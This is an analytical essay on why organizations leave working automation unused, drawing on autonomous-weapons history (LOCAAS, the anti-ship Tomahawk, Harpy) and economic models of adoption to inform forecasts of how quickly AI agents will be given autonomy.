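# Why available automation goes unused, and what that means for forecasts of AI agents

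## What it means for available automation to go unused

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person used to do, a definition close to the one in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard. Available automation goes unused when an organization has a machine that can do a job but people go on doing it. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles of ground for mobile missile launchers, and attack anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never issued it to a unit. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), written by a former US deputy secretary of defense, Pentagon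 leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high.

An available capability is automation that an organization has built, bought or seen demonstrated at the level the task requires. Non-adoption is a decision, or a long failure to decide, that leaves such a capability unused. Anyone forecasting the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction, needs to know how often this happens and how long it lasts. Many long delays in the past would be a reason to expect organizations to use agents later, rather than soon after the agents become capable, but only if the unused machines were good enough for the task. That is hard to establish for many of the best-known cases.

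### From demonstration to routine use

An organization adopts a machine in five stages: demonstration, purchase, deployment, permission to use, and routine use. It can stop at any stage.

A demonstration shows the machine doing the task in front of people who could buy it. Plenty of buyers watch and go no further; telephone companies and building owners kept human operators for decades after automatic exchanges and elevators worked. Purchase means that the organization has spent money, either on a finished product or on developing its own. LOCAAS stopped there. (Armed forces usually pay for development before they have seen anything work, so with weapons the first two stages often come in reverse order.)

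Fielding a system means issuing it to the people who would operate it, whether or not they are allowed to use it or want to. The US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the early 1980s and never used it in combat. Operators have permission when their rules allow them to switch the function on, and this permission is often partial. The Army's Patriot air defense system and the Navy's Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s. But *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that militaries keep defensive weapons of this kind under human supervision and intend them to fire by themselves only when an attack leaves people too little time to respond.

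Routine use, where the machine is the ordinary way of getting the job done, is a matter of degree, which can be measured in software. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with a little over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Even the experienced users therefore kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

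It helps to separate the stages because different people control them. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. Neither approval obliges any commander to use the weapon, so it can stall several times for unrelated reasons. An adoption lag, the time between a working demonstration and a given level of use, also has no meaning unless the level is stated, because the first purchase and daily use can be decades apart.

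### Autonomy as a property of functions

Few machines are fully automatic or fully manual, though stories of refused automation are usually about a whole machine, such as a pilotless aircraft or a driverless train. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function, each to a different extent: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Boulanin and Verbruggen take the same approach to weapons. They define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment, and they consider the word "imprecise, if not meaningless" when applied to an entire system. For example, a missile may navigate by itself but depend on a person to choose its target.

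What counts as non-adoption depends on whether a person selects the targets. American forces have used munitions that home in by themselves since May 1943, when the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo first went into action against German submarines. By Work's account, they have been far more cautious about weapons that choose targets nobody has picked out. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces deployed in 1999 and used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armored vehicle on its own. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a person has first selected the group of vehicles. LOCAAS searched for a group that no person had located, and the Pentagon did not deploy it. The US military's position on autonomous munitions therefore depended on how much of the target selection was left to the weapon.

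Three terms describe a person's role in a given function. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. In full autonomy, or "human out of the loop", nobody can intervene. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, searches for, selects and attacks targets without further human choice. A Patriot battery in automatic mode meets that definition even though its crew can override it.

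These terms are hard to apply consistently. US policy counts a fire-and-forget missile as a human-in-the-loop weapon because an operator chose the target, even though nobody approves anything after launch. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, objects to the vocabulary because it suggests a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. Britain has used a much more demanding definition, under which an autonomous system must understand higher-level intent, and hardly any existing weapon meets it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The US definition may also change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues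 that the definition should include the software that selects targets as well as the munition that hits them. Any count of unused autonomous weapons therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

Writers on AI agents make a similar distinction between capability and autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, and grade it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver is a human in the loop, while an observer is closer to a supervisor. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for the autonomy its owner allows it. Capability informs that autonomy but does not determine it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely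 on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks cannot show when an agent is able to do the work but is not allowed to.

### Three tests for a real puzzle

A machine may go unused because an organization is irrationally cautious or because the machine isn't good enough. Its disuse is puzzling only if the machine met the standard for the whole task rather than just for a demonstration, its benefits exceeded its full costs, and the organization knew both.

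Automation has to be judged on the whole task, because demonstrations make machines look more capable than they are. Automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that its performance falls off quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and attacks radars, can recognize a radar but cannot tell whether civilians are near it. When the Department of Defense updated its directive in 2023, it required a weapon to have shown its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". This is hard to show for complex systems, because the more situations a machine can respond to, the more combinations its testers would have to try, until exhaustive testing becomes impossible.

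Figures for AI agents need the same care. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with Claude Code's working turns, only one in a thousand of which lasted longer than about 42 minutes, but warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, and it comes from an idealized setting where mistakes have no consequences, while the 42 minutes is Claude Code's own running time. Few employers would also leave a worker unsupervised at a 50% success rate. Anthropic's internal usage is better evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled while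 human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These users were handing over more and getting better results, but they work for the company that makes the tool.

Full costs go well beyond the purchase price. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what the remaining people do and can place new coordination demands on them. When tasks are highly interdependent, automating one forces changes in others, and the cost of those changes should be counted too. Unmanned systems also need people. CSIS counts three to six behind a single small attack drone in Ukraine. For a military, full costs also include the period when a unit has given up its old method but is not yet good at the new one. The expected harm from the machine's errors should be included, but not any extra penalty that falls on a decision-maker because a machine made the error instead of a person. That penalty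 is one of the things to be explained, and counting it as a cost would make every refusal look sensible by definition.

The requirement of knowledge is easy to forget in hindsight. A historian may be able to show that a machine would have paid for itself, but the managers of the time had no such proof. Evidence that somebody knew doesn't help much either. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to use autonomy more aggressively in its missions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That shows what the advisers believed, but not whether the officials who controlled the budgets had grounds to believe it too.

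By Work's account, LOCAAS does poorly on these tests. It hit its intended targets in trials, but it also had to avoid hitting anything else, and the Pentagon's leaders thought the danger grew with the area and duration of the search. A data link to a human operator would have dealt with that danger, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit. So the first test is in doubt, and adding the link makes the second harder to pass. Work cites the episode to show that the US military will give up weapons it cannot trust, which suits the argument that it can be relied on with such weapons in future. Even so, on the facts Work gives, the decision looks more like a reasonable judgment about an unproven weapon than a refusal to use a proven one.

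### Five possible brakes and a rival explanation

A brake is anything other than lack of capability that delays or prevents use. Five candidates recur in the literature.

- Doctrine: an organization's standing rules and accepted methods may require a person at some step, or may have no place for the machine.
- Liability: whoever authorizes a machine may pay more for its error than for an equal human error, a condition known as blame asymmetry.
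- Doubts about reliability: people may go on distrusting a machine after its record has given them reason to trust it.
- Norms: people inside or outside the organization may hold that a machine ought not to do the task, however well it does it.
- Organizational culture: staff whose standing rests on doing the work themselves may resist whatever replaces them.

Available automation may go unused because it isn't worth using, rather than because something is holding it back. Boulanin and Verbruggen's list of obstacles to autonomy in weapons includes both kinds of reason. Institutional resistance, law and norms hold automation back, while immature technology and limited budgets suggest that refusing it was correct. Doubts about reliability can be either kind. They are a sound reason for refusal if they match the machine's actual error rate, and they count as holding automation back only if they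 persist after the evidence has shown them to be unfounded.

Some of the candidates are also weaker, or work less directly, than their reputation suggests. Directive 3000.09 prohibits no type of weapon, as both the Congressional Research Service and War on the Rocks point out, although commentators often describe it as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It can slow adoption only through the time and trouble of getting approval. Norms have wide support but little legal force so far. By Stop Killer Robots' count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 governments favored binding rules during a UN review conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference then failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it. If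 norms restrain those two militaries, they do so without a dedicated treaty. The evidence for culture is more vivid. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a survey in which a third of the participating US Air Force pilots would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. But such an aircraft still has a pilot on the ground, so the survey is a better measure of attachment to flying from a cockpit than of hostility to automation.

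### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives preserve the reasons officials gave at the time. The third test depends on these reasons because they are often the only record of what an organization knew. But officials wrote them for superiors, auditors or the public, and an officer who is worried about his or her career has reason to write about safety instead.

Experiments can establish whether seeing an algorithm's mistakes causes people to reject it. Psychologists show the mistakes to one randomly chosen group, hide them from another, and compare the groups' choices. They use this method to study algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment after seeing an algorithm err, even when the algorithm performs better. But the subjects are individuals making small decisions. In a navy or a hospital, committees, budgets and lawyers may weaken this reluctance or strengthen it.

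Adoption data show how long a delay lasted and how quickly it ended, at least for the cases someone chose to collect, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so the company infers that users' growing trust probably played a part alongside better models. It may well have, but the product was also improving over those months and users were taking on more ambitious projects, which could have contributed too. After mid-January, as the number of users doubled, the figure slipped back.

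## Theories of why an organization leaves automation unused

When rival theories predict different endings to a delay in adopting automation, the way the delay ended can help show which theory is right. Managers who refuse a machine because they would be blamed for its errors should accept it once someone else shares the blame. Managers who are waiting for a better model should buy when improvements slow down. Most of the theories amount to a claim about one term in a simple formula for when a machine is worth using, so the formula makes their predictions easier to compare.

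### When the machine is worth using

Suppose an organization pays people to do the same task many times. A machine would save the labor cost of each task, c, but somebody usually has to check its work, which costs v, so the net saving per task is c − v.

Both the machine and the people make mistakes. Let L be the loss from one error, e_m the machine's error rate after checking, and e_h the human error rate. The expected loss per task is L·e_m with the machine and L·e_h without it. A machine that errs less often than people therefore reduces expected losses from errors as well as labor costs.

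The decision-maker may not bear all of these losses. Let a be the share of the loss from a machine error that falls on the decision-maker, in money, reputation or career prospects, and let b be the corresponding share for a human error. Switching to the machine then changes the decision-maker's expected loss by L(a·e_m − b·e_h).

The last term is the one-time cost of reorganizing, K, which includes retraining staff and rewriting procedures. Spread over N tasks, it comes to K/N for each. The decision-maker comes out ahead by using the machine when

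c − v − L(a·e_m − b·e_h) > K/N

This example uses invented figures and leaves out K for now. The machine saves $20 of labor per task, checking its work costs $15, and each error costs $10,000. The machine errs in 0.1% of tasks and people err in 0.2%. If the decision-maker bears both kinds of loss in full (a = b = 1), the machine saves $5 in labor after checking and another $10 in avoided errors, a gain of $15 per task. If the decision-maker instead bears the whole loss when the machine errs but only a tenth of it when an employee does (a = 1, b = 0.1), the machine's errors cost that person $10 per task and the employees' errors only $2. The $5 saving then becomes a $3 loss, so the machine stays unused even though it errs half as often as people do.

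The $18 difference between the two results is entirely due to blame asymmetry. The formula measures the organization's interest when a and b are both 1, which is the right version for judging whether a refusal is puzzling, and using their true values instead predicts what the decision-maker will do.

Cheaper checking can overcome the asymmetry without anybody's share of the blame changing:

| Checking cost per task (v) | Gain if a = b = 1 | Gain if a = 1, b = 0.1 |
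|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | −$3 |
| $12 | $18 | $0 |
| $5 | $25 | $7 |
| $0 | $30 | $12 |

But the checks have to stay just as good. If the organization stopped checking and the machine's error rate rose to 0.3%, the decision-maker would lose $8 per task instead of $3.

If the cost of checking returns to $15, a decision-maker who gets full credit for the money saved would accept the machine only if its error rate fell below 0.07%, about a third of the human rate. One who got no credit would require a rate under 0.02%, a tenth of the human rate. In the original example, labor costs above $23 per task would also lead the decision-maker to accept the machine, so when a refusal ends during a labor shortage, it is hard to tell whether blame was the obstacle. Better evidence would be a machine that came into use soon after a change in who answers for its errors, such as a new insurance contract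 or a law protecting those who approve it, while the machine and its costs stayed the same.

One reason b might be smaller than a is that people usually blame a human error on the employee who made it, but may blame a machine's error on whoever approved the machine. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people assign blame this way. Career incentives could have a similar effect. Drawing on interviews and service as an Army aviation officer, Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that promotion in the US military rewards avoiding failure more than unexpected success. That would make officers wary of any experiment, whether or not it involved a machine, so it is better evidence of general caution than of blame asymmetry.

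The reorganization cost matters most when tasks are few. If an organization gained $15 per task and had to spend $1.5 million on reorganizing, it would need more than 100,000 tasks to make a net gain. The same machine could therefore be worth buying for a large hospital but not for a small one.

### The value of waiting

A buyer can usually wait, but the formula leaves out that option. Waiting has value when the purchase is irreversible (the buyer could not recover the money) and the buyer will know more later. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) set out the theory in a book on how firms decide when to invest. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), an earlier paper, includes a two-period example.

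Suppose a firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price has gone up, a plan worth $386 today. Waiting gives up the first year's sale but avoids owning a factory whose widgets sell for $50. It is worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, so that the expected income is at least 1.7 times the cost.

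Improving technology is a reason to wait even when nothing is uncertain. In an example that keeps most of Pindyck's numbers, an $800 machine bought today saves $100 a year forever, starting now, and next year's model costs the same but saves $150 a year. Buying today is again worth $300, while waiting for the new model is worth $773. An early buyer wouldn't replace the old machine after a year, because the extra $50 a year is worth only $550 and the new machine costs $800. Buying today would be better only if the maker offered an upgrade for less than $30.

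Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, analyzed a firm that makes an irreversible choice without knowing how soon better versions will come or how much better they will be. According to Smith and Ulu (2012), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, a buyer facing such a one-time choice should wait until the technology's value exceeds its cost by some margin. They consider it more realistic to assume that the buyer can adopt now and buy again later.

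Customers who rent software by the month, with new versions included, can upgrade at little cost, so the software itself gives them little reason to wait. Changing staff can give them more reason. Pindyck notes that the costs of hiring, training and firing can make an investment in workers partly irreversible. An organization that replaced its experienced employees with an AI agent might not be able to get them back.

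A rational buyer won't wait forever to decide on a machine that stays the same. *Uncertainty Information Acquisition and Technology Adoption* (2022) describes a 1985 model by McCardle in which a buyer gathers information about how much a technology would help. The buyer adopts it if the expected benefit rises above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps gathering information. As the estimate becomes more precise, the two thresholds converge on the cost of adoption, and the buyer has to decide. The model therefore doesn't explain why an organization would still be studying the same machine after 30 years.

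If buyers are waiting for better technology, they should buy when improvement slows, when upgrades become cheap, or when a competitor threatens to adopt it first. An announcement that the technology is about to improve faster should make them wait longer, but it would give a manager worried about blame no reason to delay.

Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, argues that companies considering generative AI should not wait for better models. Costa thinks the main obstacle is the work of fitting a model into the organization, which a smarter model will not do for them. If so, waiting saves little. But Costa works for a technology services firm, relies partly on illustrative figures, and assumes that better models won't make the fitting easier. An agent that needed less checking or fewer changes to a company's other software would reduce both v and K.

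### Changes that pay only in combination

So far K has been a fixed sum, and the machine's benefit has not depended on anything else the organization does. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what happens in modern manufacturing when the benefit of one activity does depend on others. Two activities are complementary if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. When activities are strongly complementary, changing only one of them can lose money even though changing all of them would be profitable.

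A hypothetical warehouse could buy robots, rebuild its aisles to suit them, or do both. Robots alone would lose $3 million, because they would keep getting stuck in aisles laid out for people. New aisles alone would lose $2 million, because the staff would have farther to walk. Together they would earn $6 million. A manager who tried each change alone would correctly conclude that it was a mistake on its own. But once the new aisles were in place, adding the robots would be worth $8 million, because it would turn a $2 million loss into a $6 million gain.

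Pilot projects often put a new machine into an old routine, so a failed pilot is weak evidence that the machine is bad. But complementarity can also serve as an excuse, because the seller of a bad machine can always say that the customer didn't change enough. To be convincing, the argument needs an example of an organization that changed everything and gained from it.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives an example from the mid-19th century, when every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together to move forces quickly, and other armies then reorganized to do the same. Steckler expects autonomous drones to require a similar effort, because using them to full effect would mean redesigning doctrine, force structure,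 training and logistics. Feigenbaum and Gross use an economic model of interdependent tasks to explain the slow automation of telephone exchanges.

If a machine sits idle because of complementarity, small improvements to it should make little difference until it is profitable without other changes. In the warehouse, the robots would first have to become $3 million more valuable. Adoption should come sooner where one person has the authority to change all the activities together, or where a new organization starts without the old arrangements. It should also be abrupt, because changing only some of the activities is unprofitable.

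### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all because they require different amounts of money and organizational change. The theory applies to major changes in how armed forces fight, not to single machines. The money required depends especially on the unit cost of the hardware and whether a commercial market helps pay for its development. An innovation requires more organizational change if it disrupts what the organization sees as its critical task, or if it lowers the status of an elite such as an air force's fighter pilots.

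The two requirements, money and reorganization, can vary independently. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons were very expensive but did not require much reorganization, so cost was the main limit on their spread. Carrier warfare required a lot of both. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was committed to battleships and at first wanted the planes mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields. After everyone could see that this was the better use, the Soviet Union tried for decades to copy it and failed. Most other countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and missiles.

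The theory therefore predicts that when money is the obstacle, organizations will adopt automation after its unit cost falls or a commercial version becomes available. A lower price won't help much if the obstacle is organizational. In that case, younger organizations should adopt first, and older ones should follow after they have changed who gets promoted.

In 2018 Horowitz applied this to AI, predicting that Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video automatically, would be comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. He expected much more resistance to swarms of cheap drones that replaced crewed aircraft. The first forecast has held up well. Steckler cites an official's account that computer vision in the Maven system raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000.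 Autonomous drones have spread much less. Resistance is one possible reason. Another is that, according to Steckler, the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

The theory's critics say that it cannot distinguish an organization that is unable to adopt something from one that doesn't want it. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, a dissertation by a US Air Force officer, calls it a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that organizations will change if they can and won't if they can't. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, use data to make the same criticism. Horowitz had found that, among 233 terrorist groups, newer ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, and he attributed this to their greater flexibility. But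 he had assumed that every group was interested in the tactic, so he counted any group that didn't use it as incapable. When Gilli and Gilli added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armored vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, the variable meant to capture flexibility lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

Horowitz replied that armored vehicles are a poor measure, because most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations. That criticism of their substitute is fair, but his original study still has no measure of how much each group stood to gain. Gilli and Gilli accept organizational explanations in some cases, and in other work they found that organizational problems limit the spread of drone warfare. Their objection applies to any count of organizations that left a machine unused. Without some measure of what the machine would have been worth to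 each organization, those that had little reason to use it will be counted as unable to.

### Three schools of military innovation research

Scholars have mostly explained military innovation by the usefulness of the innovation, the institutions that have to approve it, or the culture of the service that would use it. Grant turned each explanation into a hypothesis that evidence could contradict, then tested all three on ten American drone programs.

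The utility school, which Grant calls rationalism, goes back to Barry Posen's work in the 1980s. Posen argued that militaries change when civilian leaders, alarmed by a foreign threat, make them change. In Grant's version, a service will accept an advanced machine only when it faces a threat that its existing methods cannot handle. This implies that a service will adopt the machine once such a threat appears. Deborah Avant, a political scientist of the institutional school, objected that civilian leaders do not always have the time or desire to intervene.

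Even when they intervene, it may not be enough. In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key reason for the shortfall. The money came through the military services, which insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Steckler also blames weak American drone manufacturing, which is a shortage of supply rather than a refusal to use what exists.

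Members of the institutional school, who explain innovation by bargaining among and within organizations that want resources and prestige, would have expected the trouble with the services. Grant hypothesizes that a service will buy an advanced system only if its own leaders, Congress, the defense secretary's office and the main manufacturers all support it at the same time. Non-adoption should therefore end once they all do, even if the threat and the machine have not changed. Stephen Rosen, another member of the school, found that promising inventions stalled when a service did not move talented officers into the new field, so on his account creating a career path should matter more than a larger appropriation.

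The cultural school attributes unused automation to shared beliefs about what the organization is for and what kind of people belong in it. On this view, a service will leave a useful machine idle if the machine does not fit those beliefs, even if there is money and political support for using it. The school predicts that the service will start using the machine after a different group rises to the top or somebody finds a role for it that the dominant group can accept.

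The US Army's experience with drones and helicopters fits this account. In Iraq in 2006, an Army aviation brigade paired drones from Task Force ODIN with crewed Apache helicopters. According to Steckler, the brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, said that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army made such pairing part of its regular structure from 2014, with the drones as assistants to the helicopters. In 2016 the general in charge of its aviation center explained why he did not want many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." He was speaking under budget pressure, so the remark may also have been about money. But he gave this reason at the time, so it is better evidence than a historian's later impression of how pilots think.

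War is a poor test of the three schools because they all predict that adoption will speed up in wartime. A serious war makes the machine more valuable, pushes civilian leaders to intervene, loosens procedures and discredits the old guard, all at once. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainians resisted small piloted drones as too low-tech until demand from the front overrode them. Any of the three schools could explain this episode. Peacetime changes that affect only one cause, such as a new promotion rule, are more informative.

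### Culture as an explanation after the fact

Culture can explain any outcome once the outcome is known. Carl Builder, who wrote a standard reference on the personalities of the American services, concluded that the US Air Force worships technology, while Morton Halperin, a scholar of bureaucratic politics, concluded that its essence is flying combat missions. Builder's description would explain why the Air Force bought an advanced drone, and Halperin's would explain why it turned the drone down. Steckler's account of the Army is just as flexible. It describes a culture that resists new methods but clings to them once it has adopted them, which is how the Army came to keep pairing Apaches with the aging Shadow drone until 2025, years after units had begun leaving their Shadows behind on deployments.

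Horowitz acknowledges that cultural arguments risk being tautological, because it can be hard to tell whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried. Grant adds that culture is hard to define and changes over time, and that even the best-known case studies have not produced strong evidence of causation.

Researchers could test a cultural explanation by measuring culture before the decision and stating in advance what the measurement predicts. Horowitz cites Emily Goldman's research on the Ottoman Empire as a reason to develop measures of how open an organization is to new ideas. He suggests that militaries will be more open if they are younger, spend heavily on research, and define their critical task broadly. An investigator could also record what share of a service's top posts pilots hold, or survey its officers before anyone offers them a new machine. If services with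 different scores were then offered the same machine at a similar cost, and the scores predicted which ones used it, culture would help explain their decisions.

Other explanations, like cultural ones, can be adjusted after the event to fit a refusal. In the example at the start, anyone free to choose b afterwards could explain the refusal of a machine with half the human error rate by setting b below 0.25. Waiting for a better machine is almost as easy to use as an explanation, because one is nearly always on the way. To attribute a refusal to blame asymmetry, an investigator needs records from before the decision, such as disciplinary cases or insurance terms, that show what happened to people who approved a machine that failed and to people who supervised an employee who failed.

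## Case histories of autonomous weapons that were fielded but seldom used

The US Navy carried the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile for about twelve years and never fired it in combat. It is the best-known case of a military fielding a fully autonomous weapon but not using it, and unlike in most such cases, a witness has explained why.

### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The U.S. Navy wanted a missile that could sink Soviet warships beyond the horizon. A ship or submarine launched it toward the target's expected location, where it flew a search pattern, looked for the radar signature of a Soviet ship, and attacked if it found one. Nobody could call it back. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes it as the first operational fully autonomous weapon, in service from 1982 to 1994. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, asked Bryan McGrath, a retired naval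 officer who had trained on the missile in the 1980s, why the Navy gave it up.

The missile was hard to target because its range was longer than that of the ship's own sensors. Something else, such as a helicopter or a patrol aircraft, had to find the target first, and unless that aircraft stayed to watch, the target could move away unseen while the missile was in flight. The missile was also slow. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval weapon choice* gives its speed as Mach 0.75, roughly 500 knots at sea level, so it would have needed half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In that time a warship making 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the radius doubles and the area grows to about 2,800 square nautical miles.

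The search pattern was meant to solve this problem, but it created another, because the missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. If there were one merchant ship for every 1,000 square nautical miles of sea, the smaller circle would contain 0.7 merchant ships on average and the larger one 2.8. McGrath called the missile "a weapon we just didn't want to fire." Scharre writes that the risk of hitting a merchant ship might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but that in anything less a captain was unlikely to get approval to shoot.

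McGrath also worried about wasting the missile, since a ship carried only a few and any missile fired into an area with no enemy ship would be lost. Even with a missile that could search for itself, he said he would want to know that something was there before launching, because "I may have to fight tomorrow." When Scharre asked which feature he would most like in a future weapon, he chose a datalink over autonomy. With a link, the crew could update the target's position or divert the missile to another target. On this account, the missile searched by itself because the Navy had no good way to communicate with it over that distance.

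The missile failed the first test in any situation short of all-out war, since the task was to sink a warship without sinking anything else. It did poorly on the second because each launch on a vague sighting used up a scarce missile. The officers knew all this at the time, so the third test gives no reason to call them mistaken. Their doubts about reliability matched the missile's real limits and did not hold back its use more than those limits justified. The lack of combat use is also less telling than it sounds, because the Navy bought the missile for a war with the Soviet Union that never came. When American forces fought Iranian ships in the crowded Persian Gulf in 1988, they were close enough to use shorter-range weapons.

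McGrath is one officer, speaking some two decades after the missile left service, and he described a general reluctance, not a specific case in which an admiral refused a captain's request to fire. But the Naval Institute's account gives much the same technical reason without relying on officers' attitudes toward the weapon. The fleet could not yet find and identify ships several hundred miles away.

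The missile's later history also fits this explanation. The Navy took its anti-ship Tomahawks off its warships in 1994 and, according to CSIS, later converted them to Block IV, a land-attack version with a two-way satellite link. In 2017 it began planning to give Block IV missiles an anti-ship role, with a new seeker, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported. The Navy thus returned to the idea when it had a missile it could communicate with. But by then it also faced a much larger Chinese fleet, which would have made a long-range anti-ship missile more attractive whatever its electronics, so the timing doesn't show whether the satellite link or the Chinese fleet renewed the Navy's interest.

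### Weapons that can come home

McGrath's remark about fighting tomorrow led Scharre to a more general argument. An autonomous searching weapon is attractive mainly because a commander can launch it without knowing exactly where the target is. But a weapon that cannot be recovered is most likely to be wasted when the target's location is uncertain. A drone that finds nothing can fly home with its munitions and go out again the next day.

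Some invented figures show how much more it can cost to find and strike targets with single-use missiles than with a reusable drone. If one search in four finds a valid target and each search uses up a $1 million missile, each target found costs $4 million. A $10 million drone that costs $50,000 to fly on a one-day search, with a 1% chance of being shot down, has an expected cost of $150,000 per search. Four searches and a $200,000 munition bring the drone's cost per target to $800,000.

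However, this advantage depends on the drone returning. With these figures, the missile is cheaper if the enemy shoots down more than about 9% of drones per flight. The argument also weakens when the expendable weapon is very cheap, like many of the small attack drones in Ukraine. It explains why navies were slow to use million-dollar missiles that searched for their own targets, but it gives no reason to expect similar reluctance to use a machine whose failures cost almost nothing.

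### Harpy and Harop

The Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting weapon, attacks without a human approving the particular target. Scharre compares it with the HARM, an American missile that attacks the same kind of target. The HARM is in the air for about four and a half minutes, so the pilot has to fire it at a radar whose location is already known. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours and search along 500 kilometers, so its user only needs to believe that enemy radars are somewhere in the area.

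Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought the Harpy, and China reportedly made its own version. The Harpy's targets were easier to identify than those of the anti-ship Tomahawk, since an active radar emits a recognizable signal and few civilian objects emit similar ones. It was also most useful to militaries that lacked the aircraft, satellites and communications needed to locate radars in advance. The United States had those, which may be why it could manage with the HARM. It began developing a searching anti-radar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, but canceled it before development was complete.

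The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a communications link and a mode in which a human operator picks the target. The link's usefulness is a more likely reason for this design than pressure from norms against autonomy. The Harpy can attack only radars that are transmitting. An operator watching through the Harop's camera can also attack a vehicle or a switched-off radar, and can call off the attack if civilians appear. Azerbaijan used the Harop this way against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020.

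The Harpy therefore passes the first test for one narrow task. It also passes the second for some militaries, and those militaries bought it. Scharre asks more broadly why the Harpy was the only fully autonomous weapon of its type still in use when he wrote, even though the technology had existed for decades. He answers that simple recognition software made such weapons less useful, and that commanders hesitated to expend them without a known target. A military could rationally hold back for either reason. But very little public information exists about how often the Harpy's owners have used it, or under what rules, so restrictions at the permission stage could easily go unnoticed.

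### Automatic air and missile defense

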